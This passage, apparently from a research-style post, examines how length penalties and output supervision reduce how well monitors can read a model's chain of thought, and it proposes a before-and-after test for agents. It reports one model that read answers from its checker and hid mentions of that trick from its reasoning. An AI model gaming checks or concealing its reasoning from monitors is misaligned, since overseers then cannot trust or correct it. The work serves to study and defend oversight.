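| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model with the tightest limit, 4,096 tokens, was the easiest to monitor, though it performed slightly worse on the tasks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that longer responses encourage diffuse, repetitive reasoning. Their limit is much looser than L1's 512 tokens, so the two sets of results are compatible. Removing padding may help a monitor at first, but further cuts may remove the explanation. However, Xiong and colleagues tested only one small model this way and didn't try a tighter limit.

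They also found that training on hard problems, which the model solved in at most half of its attempts, gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easier problems. An agent trained mostly on hard tasks could therefore be difficult to monitor even if its reasoning had not been shortened.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

The simplest precaution is to avoid making the reasoning as short as possible. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, the hard cap, which doesn't push answers already below it to get shorter, did less damage than L1 at its smallest budget. If a model follows a requested length, developers can also give it a larger budget for risky tasks than for routine ones.

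The choice of training data may help too. Xiong and colleagues trained models on tasks with checkable instructions, such as constraints on the form of an answer. Qwen3-4B reached a peak monitorability of 0.54 over 800 updates on mathematics, code and science, and 0.64 when 600 updates on that mixture were followed by 600 on instruction-following tasks. The same change raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's peak from 0.42 to 0.57. Including instruction-following tasks in the mixture from the start also raised the peaks, to 0.63 and 0.50, without extra updates. Nobody combined this training with a length penalty, so it is promising but unproven as a remedy.

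*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that penalizing only an agent's outputs can also change its reasoning. A model that learns to produce harmless-looking outputs may start to write harmless-looking reasoning, and training also reinforces any reasoning that makes such outputs more likely. The post *Paper: Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* describes an environment where a model could reliably solve a problem only by reading the answer from the program that checked it. When penalized for mentioning that program in its output, the model still nearly always submitted the right answer, but the monitor found fewer mentions of the trick in its reasoning.

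The effect disappeared completely when separate models wrote the reasoning and the output and the output penalty applied only to the output's tokens. These methods suit a penalty on tool calls or on the wording of a final report. They can't prevent the harm from a penalty on reasoning tokens, because that penalty is designed to change the reasoning.

A different kind of training can also limit other side effects, such as weaker refusals. Zeng and colleagues trained on preferred responses chosen with safety in mind, which shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much smaller losses than L1. They didn't test whether a monitor could still read the shortened reasoning.

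### A test to run before and after training

A developer can adapt these experiments to an agent by planting influences in its tool results. For example, a shopping agent might be asked to choose the best laptop for a stated purpose, and in half of the rollouts it would also find a note saying that the user's manager prefers a certain brand. The developer measures how much the note changes the agent's choices, then gives the reasoning to a monitor. Every version of the agent should be tested with the same tasks and the same monitor, and the comparison should use tasks on which the note influences every version.

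Four sets of reasoning are needed to find the cause of a loss. The detection rates here are invented.

| Reasoning given to the monitor | Influence detected |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 70% |
| Control, trained without a length penalty | 68% |
| Control's reasoning, with sentences deleted at random to match the penalised agent's length | 56% |
| Penalised agent | 42% |

The first two rows differ by 2 points, which is the effect of ordinary training. Random deletion lowers the score by another 12 points, to 56%, because there is less text to read. The penalised agent scores 14 points lower still. Length alone can't explain this gap, since the reasoning in the last two rows is equally long. The gap indicates that the penalised agent removes or rewrites revealing sentences more often than would happen by chance.

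Random deletion can be a misleading comparison when the agent repeats itself. If 30% of the sentences remain, a single mention of the note survives 30% of the time, but at least one of three mentions survives about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Reasoning that keeps one clear mention and drops the repeats may therefore be easier to monitor than the randomly shortened text.

The test also needs enough influenced rollouts. With 100 for each version, a measured fall in the detection rate from 70% to 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it could easily be chance. With 400, the margin is less than 7 points. The developer should also count false alarms, because a monitor could detect every influence just by flagging every rollout.

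A monitor may find the right words in the reasoning even if those words don't guide the agent. Xiong and colleagues also replaced the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. For an agent, the developer could replace "choose the lighter laptop" with "choose the cheaper one" just before the agent acts. If the agent still buys the lighter laptop, it isn't following the reasoning that the monitor reads.

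If the penalised agent fails the test, the developer can repeat the test with a larger reasoning budget. If detection recovers, the agent can keep its short reasoning for routine work and use the larger budget wherever oversight matters. If it doesn't, the developer should go back to an earlier version of the model and train it with a weaker penalty.
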